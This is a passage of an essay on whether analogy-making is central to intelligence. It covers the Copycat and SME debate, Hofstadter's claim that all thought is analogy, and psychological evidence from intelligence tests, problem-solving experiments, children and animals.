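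In 1992 Hofstadter, David Chalmers and Robert French turned the ideas behind Copycat into a general argument against other models of analogy. Their opponents Forbus, Gentner and colleagues quote much of it in a 1998 reply, *Analogy just looks like high level perception*.

People can describe any real situation in many ways, most of them useless for a given analogy. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argued that finding a useful description is the hard part. Which description is useful also depends on the comparison. Copycat describes the same string differently when comparing it with different strings, so it could not have finished describing the string beforehand. They concluded that perception is inseparable from the rest of thought "even in principle", and therefore rejected the standard defense of programs like SME, that a separate module could supply the descriptions later. In their view,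 whoever selects the relevant information for SME's small descriptions has already done the intelligent part.

When SME compares the atom with the solar system, for example, both descriptions already use the same word for the orbits, leaving little to work out except which objects correspond.

Hofstadter made a similar case against ACME in 1995. Holyoak and Thagard had used it to compare the events leading up to the 1991 Gulf War with those before the Second World War. In a simplified version, the program receives the statements that Saddam is president of Iraq and Iraq invades Kuwait, and that Hitler is Führer of Germany and Germany occupies Austria, and it pairs Saddam with Hitler and Iraq with Germany. Hofstadter pointed out that the statements about Saddam and Iraq match "5 is greater than 2, and 2 is twice 1" just as well, with Saddam as 5 and Iraq as 2. ACME can also use information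 about how close words are in meaning, but Hofstadter thought this was not enough. If "president" is close to "conductor" and "invade" to "march onto", the invasion of Kuwait resembles an orchestra filing onto a stage.

According to Hofstadter, ACME could not extract the gist of a situation. In a phrase that Forbus and colleagues quote, its designers "hand shrink each real-world situation into a tiny, frozen caricature of itself".

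The example with numbers is a good argument against the claim that ACME understands the Gulf War, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that ACME models one step in understanding it. A person comparing the two wars also has to work out which country corresponds to which, and a program could model that step correctly without knowing what a country is.

### The reply from structure-mapping

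Forbus and colleagues agree that describing and comparing affect each other, but deny that this makes them inseparable. Physiologists have learned a great deal by studying the lungs and the circulation as separate systems, even though each depends on the other. Similarly, a program can alternate between describing and comparing, with each process using the latest results of the other. They add that Mitchell's own 1993 book on Copycat distinguishes the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them, so the two processes appear to be separable even in the program that was meant to show otherwise.

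Forbus and colleagues also cite an experiment by Medin, Goldstone and Gentner with drawings of three creatures. The first clearly has three prongs, the third clearly has four, and the middle one has a bump that might be a prong. People who listed what the first two had in common said that both had three prongs, while those who compared the last two said that both had four. Forbus and colleagues suggest that early vision detects only bumps, and that comparing the creatures then prompts the viewer to look again to decide whether there are three or four prongs.

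This result confirms that people partly settle on a description while they compare, as Hofstadter's group had said. But the explanation uses separate processes that take turns, so the claim that they can't be separated even in principle does not hold. The flexibility also has limits, since nobody can see six prongs on the creature with three.

PHINEAS, the program that learned about heat by comparing it with flowing water, alternates between steps in this way. For a hot brick in cold water, the analogy doesn't specify what the heat flows through. PHINEAS fills that gap using the general knowledge that a path is a kind of connection and that something immersed in water is in contact with it. The program then simulates the new theory and checks whether it explains the observations.

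So a program with a separate mapping module can extend its own descriptions, which counters the claim that modular programs cannot build them. The complaint that people have already picked out what matters still applies, because PHINEAS starts from a description of the brick as a set of changing quantities, in a vocabulary that people chose. It has to find an explanation, but it doesn't have to work out that temperature is relevant.

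#### Copycat's own hand-built parts

Forbus and colleagues make the same complaint about Copycat. Its designers chose which concepts could slip into which, how easily, and how deep each concept was. The only constraint on those numbers was that they make the program work in an appealing way. The program's perception is also limited. It receives letters as symbols rather than images, and it cannot detect that b and p are similar when flipped.

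To illustrate this drawback, they propose a puzzle that combines two subjects. If abc changes to abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? They argue that SME could choose Mars if it were given the order of the letters and the planets' distances from the sun, but that Copycat could not, however much information it had about each subject, unless someone had already linked "closer to the sun" with "earlier in the alphabet".

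That is a serious limitation, because many of the best analogies connect subjects that nobody had connected before. But SME's dependence on wording limits it in a similar way. Forbus and colleagues explain that SME cannot match LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee). It can match them if both statements use GREATER, one applied to loudness and the other to size, but someone or something has to put them into that form first.

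Forbus and colleagues call this re-representation, and they cite evidence that people have to learn it. Kotovsky and Gentner asked four-year-olds whether black-grey-black goes with big-little-big or with big-big-little. The children did no better than chance at first, but they improved after intensive practice with color alone and size alone, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. So finding a description under which two things match is itself an achievement. The 1992 critique is correct about this, and its opponents more or less agree, since they say that the result of a comparison depends crucially on the descriptions used.

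The dispute over size is easier to settle. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter had said that programs like SME use very small descriptions, and Forbus and colleagues responded by counting what those descriptions contained.

| | Copycat | PHINEAS |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 26 letters and 5 numbers | 10 fixed ones, plus any number of 13 types |
| Relational predicates | 26 | 174 |
| Rules | 24 types of codelet and 41 slippages | 64 rules, plus 10 views and 9 physical processes |
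| Entities in a sample problem | 9 | 11 |
| Relations in that problem | 15 | 88 |

By these measures PHINEAS has the larger world, which answers the objection about size. But a person may still have picked out what matters in a description with 88 relations. A better answer to this second objection is that SME's descriptions usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, such as the temperature of the sun, which SME has to ignore.

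#### A small world and what it leaves out

Hofstadter and Mitchell intended "successor" to be an idealized version of any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a group like abc could represent a family or a workplace. Marshall compares the letter world to the frictionless world in which physicists first worked out the laws of motion.

Forbus and colleagues make a less flattering comparison, to the computer vision programs of the 1970s that interpreted perfect line drawings of blocks. Many of these programs relied so heavily on straight lines and neat corners that they could not work on anything else. The comparison with physics fits Copycat better only if its methods work with other concepts. French's program Tabletop, which finds counterparts among the objects on a table, applies a similar approach to cups and cutlery, but that is another small world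 with concepts chosen by hand, so the claim to generality was still unproven.

Copycat also leaves out memory and learning. It is given both halves of the puzzle, so it never has to retrieve a similar case from memory. It also cannot store an analogy or draw a lasting schema from one. According to Forbus and colleagues, one of Hofstadter's own tests was that if earlier puzzles change people's preferred answers, they should change the program's answers too. Burns found in 1996 that earlier letter puzzles do have this effect on people. Copycat fails the test because it begins every run in the same state.

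Marshall accepts that memory and learning matter but defends postponing them until researchers understand concepts better. Copycat had no way to explain why one answer was better than another. Marshall's own program, Metacat, adds some of what Copycat lacks. It stores past answers, can compare them, and keeps a record of its own processing, which lets it stop when it is repeating itself.

These disagreements stem from a difference about evidence. Hofstadter wanted to model exceptional minds and thought that casual conversations with a few friends would show whether a program's answers, and how it reached them, seemed plausible. Forbus and colleagues reply that this makes it hard to discover one's mistakes, especially since people cannot observe most of their own mental processes. They describe the results of Mitchell's one experiment comparing people with Copycat as mixed. They are clearly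 right about the need for better evidence, because a program whose designers set its numbers by hand to give appealing answers needs a test that does not depend on what the designers and their friends find appealing.

### What counts as part of the ability

Both sides can agree that finding a good description is a large part of making an analogy, even though a program can treat it as a separate process. Whether that process counts as part of analogy-making is partly a matter of definition, but it affects the claim that abstraction and analogy-making are enough for general intelligence.

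If it does count, Evans's program and SME are no longer counterexamples, because they had only part of the ability. The full ability might include what French (2002) attributes to analogy-making in *The computational modeling of analogy making*: explaining new ideas through familiar ones, generalizing, understanding many kinds of humor, and having a basis for action in unfamiliar surroundings. A machine that could do all this would have much of what people mean by general intelligence, so the claim becomes much more plausible. It also becomes harder to show that any machine has the ability, because a puzzle made of three short strings of letters leaves out most of what a person has to ignore in ordinary life.

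Copycat is a problem for this version of the claim because it builds descriptions and maps them in a single process, yet is useless outside its alphabet. It has only 60 concepts, and a defender could blame its narrowness on that. But slippage only moves between existing concepts, and Copycat never adds a new one to its Slipnet, so some other process has to supply them. Abstraction might do so if it includes forming new concepts as well as applying old ones. Language models, which researchers later tested on the same kind of puzzle, acquire their concepts from data, so this particular objection does not apply to them.

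If finding a description does not count as analogy-making, the sufficiency claim is even harder to defend. A machine that could only map would need some other process to identify what a situation contains and which parts matter. The 1992 critique is in effect an argument for this conclusion, although it was written to defend the importance of analogy. Gentner and Forbus can easily accept the conclusion because they treat mapping as only one stage.

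Even the richer ability may not include judging whether an analogy is correct. Copycat's temperature measures only how coherent its interpretation is. In the run on xyz, the temperature was almost zero, indicating high coherence, just before the rule failed, and the program detected the failure only because its alphabet stopped at z. An engineer using an equally coherent but mistaken analogy to design a bridge might not discover the mistake until after it was built.

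## Hofstadter's claim that all thinking is analogy

Hofstadter studied letter puzzles because he thinks people do the same kind of thing all day long. In *Analogy as the Core of Cognition*, an essay from 2001, Hofstadter argues that a single process finds the word for a duck, brings back an old memory, and carries a conversation from one subject to the next. Hofstadter and Sander, in *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), made the same case in a book of about 600 pages. Reduced to its premises, the argument is this:

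1. No new case exactly repeats an old one.
2. So whenever a person applies a concept to something new, the match is inexact.
3. Inexactly matching something new with something in memory is analogy-making.
4. Thinking consists of moving from concept to concept by such matches.

If all four are true, thinking is analogy-making from start to finish.

Hofstadter objects to the phrase "analogical reasoning" because it makes analogy a kind of reasoning, and he thinks reasoning and problem-solving lie far from the core of thought. His research group at Indiana University also avoids the phrase. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, the group's members think making an analogy means recognizing what something most centrally "is". They also count the memory of a single event as a concept, because a new situation can match that memory just as it can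 match a general idea.

### Concepts as bundles of analogies

Hofstadter's best example is the word "shadow". People call a dry region like the desert just east of Oregon's Cascade mountains a rain shadow. After a snowfall, the round green patch under a tree could be called a snow shadow. He also applies the word to the gap that a war leaves in later generations.

| Kind of shadow | What flows | What blocks it | Where less arrives |
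|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shadow | Light | A tree | A dark patch on the ground |
| Rain shadow | Rain | A mountain range | The desert beyond it |
| Snow shadow | Snow | A tree | The green patch beneath it |
| Population shadow | People, born year after year | Millions of deaths in a war | The smaller generations that follow |

Other uses fit the pattern more loosely, because it is harder to say what is flowing. A country can live in the shadow of the war, and a young swimmer in the shadow of a mother who swam in the Olympics. Hofstadter sees no sharp line between standard uses and new ones, and concludes that a concept is "a package of analogies".

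This is convincing for "shadow" as a whole, even on the narrow reading of analogy. Although a desert looks nothing like a dark patch on a lawn, they share a relation between a flow, an obstacle and the place behind it. But someone who sees the shadow of one tree and then the shadow of the next is not necessarily making an analogy in this sense.

Hofstadter extends the argument to phrases and proverbs, which he treats as names for kinds of situation. The Brooklyn Rail's favorable review, *Surfaces and Essences* (2013), quotes an example about two idioms for giving away a secret. A gang member who tells the police about a planned crime has spilled the beans, while a couple who tell friends about a pregnancy earlier than they had agreed have let the cat out of the bag. Few speakers could explain the difference, but usually only one phrase comes to mind. Slips of the tongue that blend two phrases,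 such as "easy-go-lucky" from "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky", suggest that such phrases compete.

### Chunking and the train of thought

Chunking means combining small concepts into larger ones that a person can handle as single units. Experienced chess players see groups of pieces with a shared purpose where beginners see separate pieces. Hofstadter speculates that people don't remember being babies because a baby's concepts are too small to take in a whole event. He also uses chunking to explain why the years seem to pass faster as people age. He half-seriously proposes that a person's nth year feels 1/n as long as the first, so the seventieth seems to pass twice as fast as the thirty-fifth.

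A chunk can be the memory of a whole afternoon. Hofstadter once stood at the end of a long pier in the Danish village of Frederikssund, hoping that an old friend would spot him, although they were more likely to meet by chance in the streets. About fifteen years later, he was trying to rearrange the letters of the surname Kolodner into an English word. The obvious arrangements had failed, and he had become excited about words that start with "kn". Just as he realized that this probably wouldn't work either, he remembered the pier. Walking around the village corresponds to trying the obvious arrangements. Waiting on the pier corresponds to trying "kn", since both were more romantic ideas that were less likely to succeed.

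Memories like this drive what he calls the central cognitive loop. A chunk moves from long-term to short-term memory, where the person unpacks part of it. Something in that part calls up another chunk, and so on. In his example dialogue, two people pass a church with what look like emergency sirens attached to its cross. One of them quotes the wartime slogan "Praise the Lord and pass the ammunition", then remembers a hotel that stored guests' bags in its chapel, and a friend's joke that the bags would be protected there. The other thinks of the physicist Niels Bohr, who supposedly hung a horseshoe over a door because it was said to work even for people who didn't believe in it. Hofstadter argues that because chunks are transferred and unpacked, his account goes beyond the old theory that one idea simply triggers the next.

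The loop explains how thought wanders better than how it pursues a goal. Hofstadter says everyday thought is nothing like problem-solving and calls it "a nonrandom stroll through long-term memory". He explains its direction by the concepts each person favors and by the wish to avoid cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting views. These could explain why someone keeps returning to a favorite theme, but it is less clear how they would lead a person to look up a train, buy the ticket and set an alarm, in that order.

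### The list of 1979

Analogy had a smaller role in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. There, Hofstadter named eight abilities as essential to intelligence:

- responding to situations flexibly
- taking advantage of lucky circumstances
- making sense of ambiguous or contradictory messages
- recognizing which parts of a situation matter most
- finding similarities between situations despite their differences
- drawing distinctions between situations despite their similarities
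- combining old concepts into new ones
- coming up with new ideas

Finding similarities is analogy-making under another name. If thinking is all analogy, the other seven should reduce to it as well.

Flexibility can be explained fairly well as analogy-making. Ball (2013), in *Beneath the surface*, a review for Nature, gives the example of using a spoon as a knife when there is no knife, which means seeing the spoon as a sort of knife. People often make sense of an ambiguous message by thinking of a familiar situation that it would fit, and many new ideas come from analogies.

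The rest is harder to explain as analogy. A delayed train is lucky only for someone who is running late, so recognizing the luck depends on wanting something. What matters in a situation also depends on what people want. Hofstadter and Sander point out that diners keep track of whose glass is whose, then ignore the difference when they load the dishwasher. By then their purpose has changed. Earlier dinners may remind people to keep track, but the distinction matters only because they would rather not drink from a neighbor's glass. Handling contradictory messages takes logic, since someone who hears that a meeting starts at noon and also that it starts at three has to notice that both can't be true. Even chunking is a problem, because combining two concepts is a different operation from matching one with another.

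So either these abilities depend on analogy much more than the 1979 list suggests, or "analogy" had come to cover more by 2001.

### From inexact matching to analogy

The third premise treats inexact matching as analogy. We can test this against four ordinary mental acts: recognizing a duck, following a rule of arithmetic, making a deduction, and noticing a difference.

#### Recognizing a duck

Hofstadter gives "duck" as an example of a concept that a scene can trigger. The match between scene and concept is inexact, since no two ducks send the same pattern of light to the eye. But people recognize ducks largely by attributes such as the bill, feathers and size, so in Gentner's terms the match is literal similarity rather than analogy.

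Inexact matching also takes very little machinery. Foundalis, in *Unification of Clustering, Concept Formation, Categorization, and Analogy Making*, describes a standard psychological model of how people sort things into categories. It places every remembered item on a chart of features, such as how sweet a food is and how hard its skin is. The distance between two items i and j is

d = √(w₁(xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁)² + w₂(xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂)² + …)

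where each x is an item's value on one feature and each w is the weight that the person gives that feature. Similarity falls off with distance, for example as s = e^(−cd), where a higher c means finer categories. The probability that a person calls a new item a fruit is its total similarity to the remembered fruits divided by its total similarity to everything remembered.

Suppose someone remembers one fruit, at distance 1 from the new item, and one vegetable, at distance 3. With c set to 1, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.05, so the probability of "fruit" is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), or about 88 percent.

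This is an inexact match between something new and something in memory, so by the third premise it is analogy-making. A vending machine that accepts worn coins would also qualify, because no worn coin exactly matches the machine's standard. Hofstadter could reply that human concepts are fluid in a way that a coin slot isn't, and Copycat was an attempt to show how. That is reasonable, but it means that fluidity is what makes something an analogy, and an inexact match alone isn't enough.

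#### Following a rule

Hofstadter and Sander admit that some concepts are precise. What all prime numbers have in common, for example, "is expressible precisely and unambiguously". The number 91 is odd, doesn't end in 5, and looks much like 61 or 71, which are prime. Anyone who went by resemblance would probably call it prime, but it is 7 × 13. The first premise is still true, since 91 is not the same number as any other. The second fails because whether a number is prime depends on a definition, which a person can apply without matching 91 to earlier cases.

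Analogy does affect how people understand arithmetic. Hofstadter and Sander report that most university students still think of division as sharing, as when three children share 24 candies. This makes it hard for them to invent a division story problem in which the answer is larger than the number being divided. Ten divided by a half is 20, but sharing ten candies among half a child makes no sense. A better analogy is filling half-liter bottles from ten liters of water and counting the bottles. But the student needs some way to tell that the sharing analogy fails, and the rule for dividing provides one.

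#### Making a deduction

If a key is either in the drawer or in a coat pocket, and it isn't in the drawer, it must be in the pocket. Recognizing this as an either-or situation may take a kind of categorization, but analogy does not explain why the conclusion has to be true, because a conclusion drawn from a similarity can always be false.

Hofstadter and Sander avoid this problem by defining inference as the arrival of any new element in the mind. They write that "whether this new element is right or wrong is not the point". This definition suits their aim of describing how ideas come to people, but an account of general intelligence also has to explain how people find out which of their ideas are right.

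Hofstadter could say that deduction is a small part of mental life, and he would probably be right. He admits that his view may be too ambitious, so he could also concede that deduction and exact rules are not analogy and still hold that analogy is the core of everyday thought. But general intelligence includes doing arithmetic and following arguments, so it would require more than analogy.

#### Noticing a difference

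On October 11, 2006, a small private plane crashed into a building in Manhattan. According to Hofstadter and Sander, people could not help thinking of September 11, 2001, and immediately speculated about terrorism. The stock market briefly fell, although the crash had not seriously damaged the building. Hofstadter and Sander use the episode to show how an analogy can take over a person's view of events.

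To get free of the analogy, people had to notice how the crashes differed. A defender can fairly reply that noticing differences is analogy too, since people have to line up two events before they can see how they differ. But people also had to judge that the plane's size and the lack of damage mattered more than the likeness, which required knowing something about planes and terrorist attacks. According to a review in *Science* that the bookseller Page-A-Day quotes on its page for the book, analogy is "not the endpoint of understanding, but its indispensable beginning", which would make it necessary for understanding but not sufficient.

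### True by definition, or open to doubt

The centrality claim therefore faces a dilemma. On the broad reading, which premise 3 adopts, the claim is close to true by definition, since hardly anyone denies that people use what they already know to understand new things. Hofstadter asks of the step from inexact matching to analogy, "How could anyone deny this?", which suggests that the step is a definition rather than a discovery. An engineer would also learn little from the claim about what to build, because the formula for sorting fruit counts as analogy-making along with SME and Copycat.

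On the narrow reading, in which analogy means only the mapping of relations, researchers can test Hofstadter's claim, but it may be false. People may spend most of a day recognizing things by how they look and doing what they did last time. In *Analogical learning and reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2013) make a similar claim, calling the ability to use purely relational similarity "arguably the major contributor" to human mental powers, but this is well short of Hofstadter's "everything, or very nearly so".

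Hofstadter and Sander could not adopt the narrow reading without abandoning much of their book. They dismiss puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to D" as "the Delaware of cognition", a very small part of it. They take analogies between distant subjects much more seriously, but say these still leave out categorization, which they consider the heartbeat of thought.

Several reviewers each made one half of this objection. Theo Dorgan, in The Irish Times, summarized the thesis and asked, "Did anyone seriously think things were otherwise?" Publishers Weekly called it an "interesting though not startling idea". Robert Schaefer, in the New York Journal of Books, thought that explaining the human advantage over computers by analogy and categorization was shallow and "perhaps even a tautology".

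Ball was more worried about evidence. He asked whether any mental process could be turned into an analogy, including a slip of the tongue or the convention of writing E = mc² instead of mc² = E. He saw no way of testing the thesis, and noted that the book describes how a child's concept of "mother" grows without citing any studies of children. The book still convinced him, but he suspected that after 500 pages of repetition he might have believed the thesis whether or not it was true. Forbus and colleagues made a similar complaint in 1998, calling analogy as high-level perception an attractive metaphor but "too vague to be useful as a technical proposal". Martin Cohen, in The Philosopher, found it unclear what the book means by a concept, which matters because premises 2 and 4 are about concepts.

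Hofstadter's claim can be worth making even though it is nearly true by definition. He compares his essay to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, which he says contributed to science mostly by suggesting a new way to look at familiar facts. Someone who accepts Hofstadter's view may notice similarities that others miss. But the claim can't be evidence about what a machine needs.

Hofstadter and Sander come closest to the sufficiency claim when they ask why computers were still so stupid in 2013. Computers could already calculate, remember and apply logic far better than people, yet they translated badly and could not find web pages about the idea of good faith, only pages that contained the words. Language models now do both. Hofstadter and Sander attributed people's advantage to categorization through analogy. If they were right, analogy was what a machine with speed, memory and logic still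 lacked. That is a weaker claim than saying analogy is enough by itself. Hofstadter's group also says it builds its programs to understand human minds, not to make computers smarter.

### One mechanism for ducks and relativity

Hofstadter and Sander have a better answer to the dilemma. Their answer is that the same mechanism does all of this, from someone thinking "That is a table" to Einstein arriving at general relativity. No definition can make that true, because two acts could both count as inexact matching while the brain carried them out in entirely different ways. It is therefore a claim about the mind that could turn out to be false.

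Part of their evidence comes from sentences that use one word in two senses. "The asparagus tips and the potato dumplings were delicious" sounds ordinary. Replacing the dumplings with after-dinner witticisms makes the sentence slightly odd, and replacing them with the expression of surprise on Anna's face makes it odder still. There seems to be no point where categorizing stops and analogy begins.

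Such examples are good evidence that there is no sharp line, but much weaker evidence for a single mechanism. Brightness also varies smoothly from a candle to the sun, even though a candle produces light by burning wax and the sun by fusing hydrogen.

Foundalis, who worked in Hofstadter's group, tries to identify the mechanism. His test case is another of Hofstadter's memories. Hofstadter's one-year-old daughter Monica loved the buzz that a small vacuum cleaner made when she pushed its button. She found a second button, pushed it, and was disappointed when nothing happened. Hofstadter suddenly remembered being about eight and fascinated by exponents, the small raised numbers in mathematics. He had noticed small lowered numbers in his father's physics papers and hoped for something just as wonderful, but his father told him they were only labels.

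Foundalis suggests that memory gradually strips an event of its details, such as the color of the vacuum cleaner, until only a core remains. Here the core is a child who enjoys one feature of something, expects a similar feature to be as much fun, and is disappointed. The mind then categorizes this core as it would a piece of fruit, by its closeness to other items in memory. On this account, analogy is a complex form of categorization, and people can make analogies without looking for them.

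This is a real proposal, but it leaves out two things. Foundalis compares the stripping of detail to a computer procedure that thins a silhouette into a stick figure by removing pixels from the edge inward. A memory of an afternoon has no edge to start from, so the mind needs some other way to tell that the color is a detail and the disappointment isn't. The proposal also leaves out who corresponds to whom. In the new scene, Monica takes the part of the young Hofstadter, and Hofstadter takes the part of his father. A point on a chart of features can record that two events are alike, but it doesn't record these roles. To make this analogy, the formula that sorts fruit would need an addition much like Gentner's mapping.

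Hofstadter and Sander's main evidence at the other end of the range is their chapter on Einstein, which Dorgan and Ball both admired. It traces Einstein's discoveries to his conviction that different areas of physics were alike. This conviction led him in 1905 to propose that light consists of particles, an idea that other physicists resisted for nearly two decades. Ball objected that such a detailed account of Einstein's thinking needed support from Einstein's own words, and the chapter offers almost none. Even if the account is right, it shows that Einstein used analogies, not that he used the same mechanism as a toddler who calls a Saint Bernard a sheep. When Hofstadter and Sander ask whether a shared mechanism is plausible, Schaefer replies "why not?" despite his complaints about the book.

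Ball suggested looking at whether everyday categorizing and distant analogy involve the same brain circuits. Brain injuries could also provide evidence. If some patients could still recognize a duck but could no longer match relations between two situations, that would be evidence against a single mechanism. If both abilities do depend on the same process, a machine that becomes much better at everyday categorizing should also begin to manage distant analogy, without anyone adding a separate part for it.

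## Evidence on the place of analogy in human intelligence

Evidence on whether analogy, in the narrow sense, is central to human intelligence comes from intelligence tests, problem-solving experiments, comparisons of people with other animals, and studies of brain damage.

### What intelligence tests measure

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even ones that look quite different. The British psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor that he called g. In 1923 he described two mental operations that together make up the simplest kind of analogy. In the "eduction of relations", thinking of two things makes a person aware of a relation between them, for example that white and black are opposites. In the "eduction of correlates", thinking of one thing and a relation brings to mind the thing that completes the pair, so "good" and "opposite"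 lead to "bad". Answering the question "White is to black as good is to what?" requires both operations.

Educing relations, or seeing how things are related, covers far more than analogy. Someone who sees that one gray is brighter than another has educed a relation without comparing two situations. So if g consists of educing relations, as Spearman was inclined to think, relations are central to intelligence, but analogy is only one way of using them.

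Raven's Progressive Matrices, the missing-figure puzzles that Spearman's student John Raven developed in the 1930s, come closer to testing analogy. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) explains an easy one. Each row contains a diamond, a triangle and a square, and one of the three figures has dark lines, one has striped lines and one has clear lines. The lines run vertically in one row, horizontally in the next and diagonally in the last. The bottom row already has a triangle and a diamond, so the missing figure must be a square, and the same reasoning shows that its lines must be dark and diagonal. This is a kind of analogy because the solver has to find the rules in the complete rows and apply them to the incomplete one. Harder problems have more rules, or less obvious ones, such as subtracting one figure from another.

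Raven's scores correlate highly with scores on other complex tests. Carpenter and colleagues describe an analysis of 241 high school students that mapped tests closer together the more strongly they correlated. Simple tests lie toward the edge of the map, in separate clusters for words, numbers and shapes. Raven's lies near the center with other complex reasoning tests, whatever their content. Holyoak told The MIT Press Reader that analogy tests have some of the strongest correlations, even when one uses words and another uses numbers or shapes. These correlations are the best support from mental testing for the claim that analogy is central to human intelligence.

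But a test can be at the center of the map without measuring the cause of g. *A gaggle of g's*, an article on Spearman's dispute with Godfrey Thomson, quotes Thomson's objection from 1920. Spearman's pattern of correlations would appear "however the correlations may be caused", as long as chance determines which mental processes each test draws on. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent processes that contribute equally to test scores. If one test draws on 600 of them at random and another on 500, they will have about 300 in common, and their correlation will be about

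300 / √(600 × 500) = 0.55

This can happen even if no process is part of every test. A test that draws on 900 processes will correlate more strongly with both, at about 0.73 and 0.67. So Raven's may be at the center simply because solving its problems takes so many different processes.

Carpenter and colleagues identified keeping track of goals as one process, besides finding relations, that people use to solve Raven's Progressive Matrices. They wrote two programs, one that performs like the median college student in their sample and one that performs like the best. The better program can find more abstract relations and keep track of more goals. A person who has worked out the rule for shapes, for example, has to remember it while looking for the rule for lines. Keeping track of goals helps with almost any difficult task, so it could explain part of the correlation between Raven's and other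 tests even if those tests involved no analogies.

### Noticing an analogy and using it

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) studied how people use an analogy to solve an unfamiliar problem. In the problem, a doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. Weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they combine to full strength only where they meet.

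Before trying the problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force, so he sends small groups along different roads to arrive at the same time. Others read a story about a parade, in which the solution is similar but the problem is less like the doctor's.

| What participants received | Found the solution |
|---|---|
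| No story | 8% of 50 |
| Fortress story, with a hint to use it | 76% of 47 |
| Parade story, with a hint to use it | 49% of 45 |
| Fortress story memorized along with two others, with a hint | 92% of 12 |
| Fortress story memorized along with two others, no hint | 20% of 15 |

Participants in the memory experiment who got a hint were told only that one of the stories might help, not which one or how. Those who got no hint remembered the fortress story just as well, recalling about 33 of its 43 statements, but 12 of the 15 said they had not thought of using any of the stories. Another experiment left out the two irrelevant stories, and 43 percent of its 37 participants found the solution before they got a hint; 76 percent had found it by the end. Bauernschmidt later confirmed in a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, that the hint makes a large difference.

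People therefore map a distant source onto a new problem quite well when told to, but they often fail to notice that they know a useful source. This counts against the view that people constantly match relations between distant situations. A defender of that view could reply that the participants were using closer analogies. For example, some people suggest that the doctor immunize the healthy tissue against the rays, which sounds like an analogy with vaccination. This reply is plausible, so the experiments show only that people seldom notice distant analogies unprompted.

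People notice more analogies in some conditions. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people who had failed to solve a problem used an analogous cue they came across later, without being told to. Seeing the problem first doesn't always help, though. Some of Gick and Holyoak's participants had already worked on the ray problem when they read about the fortress, and they did no better than the rest. Another approach is to provide more than one source. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) followed up earlier experiments in which people read two stories with the same kind of solution. The schema the stories share may be easier to apply than either story.

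Analogies also had drawbacks. Among participants without a story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, but only 2 percent of those with the fortress story did. Some analogies led to flawed solutions. When Gick and Holyoak asked people to solve the general's problem themselves, 24 suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of them then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. As Gick and Holyoak point out, this would affect the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. The participants may not all have believed in the idea, since they had been told to write down everything they thought of, but the analogy gave them no reason to reject it.

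### Children and other animals

Young children tend to match things by how they look and only later by how they relate, a change that Gentner calls the relational shift. This shift does not happen at a single age. *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) reports that even preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, and that the first comparisons of this kind appear between the ages of two and five, depending on the subject and the complexity of the task. If the subject matters, children probably need, in part, to know the particular relations. But they also get better at keeping several things in mind and ignoring distractions, which would help with any subject.

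Noticing a distant analogy is hard for children too. Holyoak and his students told children about a genie who rolled up a magic carpet and sent jewels through it from one bottle to another. The children then had to move balls to a bowl out of reach, using objects that included a large sheet of paper. One four-year-old thought of rolling up the paper without being given a hint. Children aged 10 to 12 almost always succeeded, at least after a hint.

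Holyoak thinks analogical reasoning begins at age three. By then, children can already talk, recognize many things and predict much of what the people around them will do. He attributes infants' early successes to specialized systems that people share with other animals, and thinks a general system for relations develops later. If he is right, much human thought begins without analogy in the narrow sense. But comparison may begin before three, since seven-month-olds can learn a simple grammar-like pattern from examples.

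Researchers test other animals with a task called relational matching. An animal shown two identical objects, AA, should choose BB over CD, and one shown two different objects, EF, should choose GH over JJ. Neither choice shares an object with the original pair, so the animal has to go by whether the objects within each pair are the same or different. David Premack at first reported that only chimpanzees with language training could do this. Later researchers found that chimpanzees could do it after some experience with tokens as symbols, and that three orangutans and a gorilla could do it without symbol training. Baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of objects.

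Penn and colleagues argue that animals can pass these tests without comparing relations. An animal only has to judge how much variety each display contains and choose the display with a similar amount. One measure of variety is entropy, which is log₂ n for n equally common kinds of item. A display of 16 different icons has an entropy of 4, a display of two different icons has an entropy of 1, and a display of identical icons has an entropy of 0 however many there are. An animal that relies on variety should therefore have trouble when a display of different icons shrinks from 16 to 2, because an entropy of 1 is harder to distinguish from 0 than an entropy of 4 is. It should have no such trouble when a display of identical icons shrinks.

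Fagot and colleagues tested two baboons and two people who had learned the task with 16 icons by reducing the sample to two. The people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as ever when the two icons were identical but fell to chance when they were different. This is good evidence about how those two baboons solved the task, but weaker evidence about the apes, which passed with pairs from the start. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could judge the variety of a pair in the same way, so passing doesn't prove that the animal understands sameness as a relation. They are right, but it doesn't follow that the apes failed to understand it.

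Penn and colleagues hold that many animals can learn relations they perceive, but only people can reason about relations between relations. They think this is why only people find analogies between things that look different, draw conclusions from logical structure, and explain events by unseen causes, such as forces or other people's beliefs. They see "compelling evidence of an absence" of these abilities in animals, rather than just a lack of evidence.

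The journal published objections alongside the article. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly, because nobody yet knew which early experiences lead to relational thought in children, and animals might do better given the same experiences. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, attributed the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives and called it premature to reduce the gap to one trait. This second objection is especially relevant to the centrality claim because, if the extinct species acquired language, better memory and relational thinking at different times, comparing people with chimpanzees would show all the differences at once and could not show which of them mattered most.

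### What brain damage takes away

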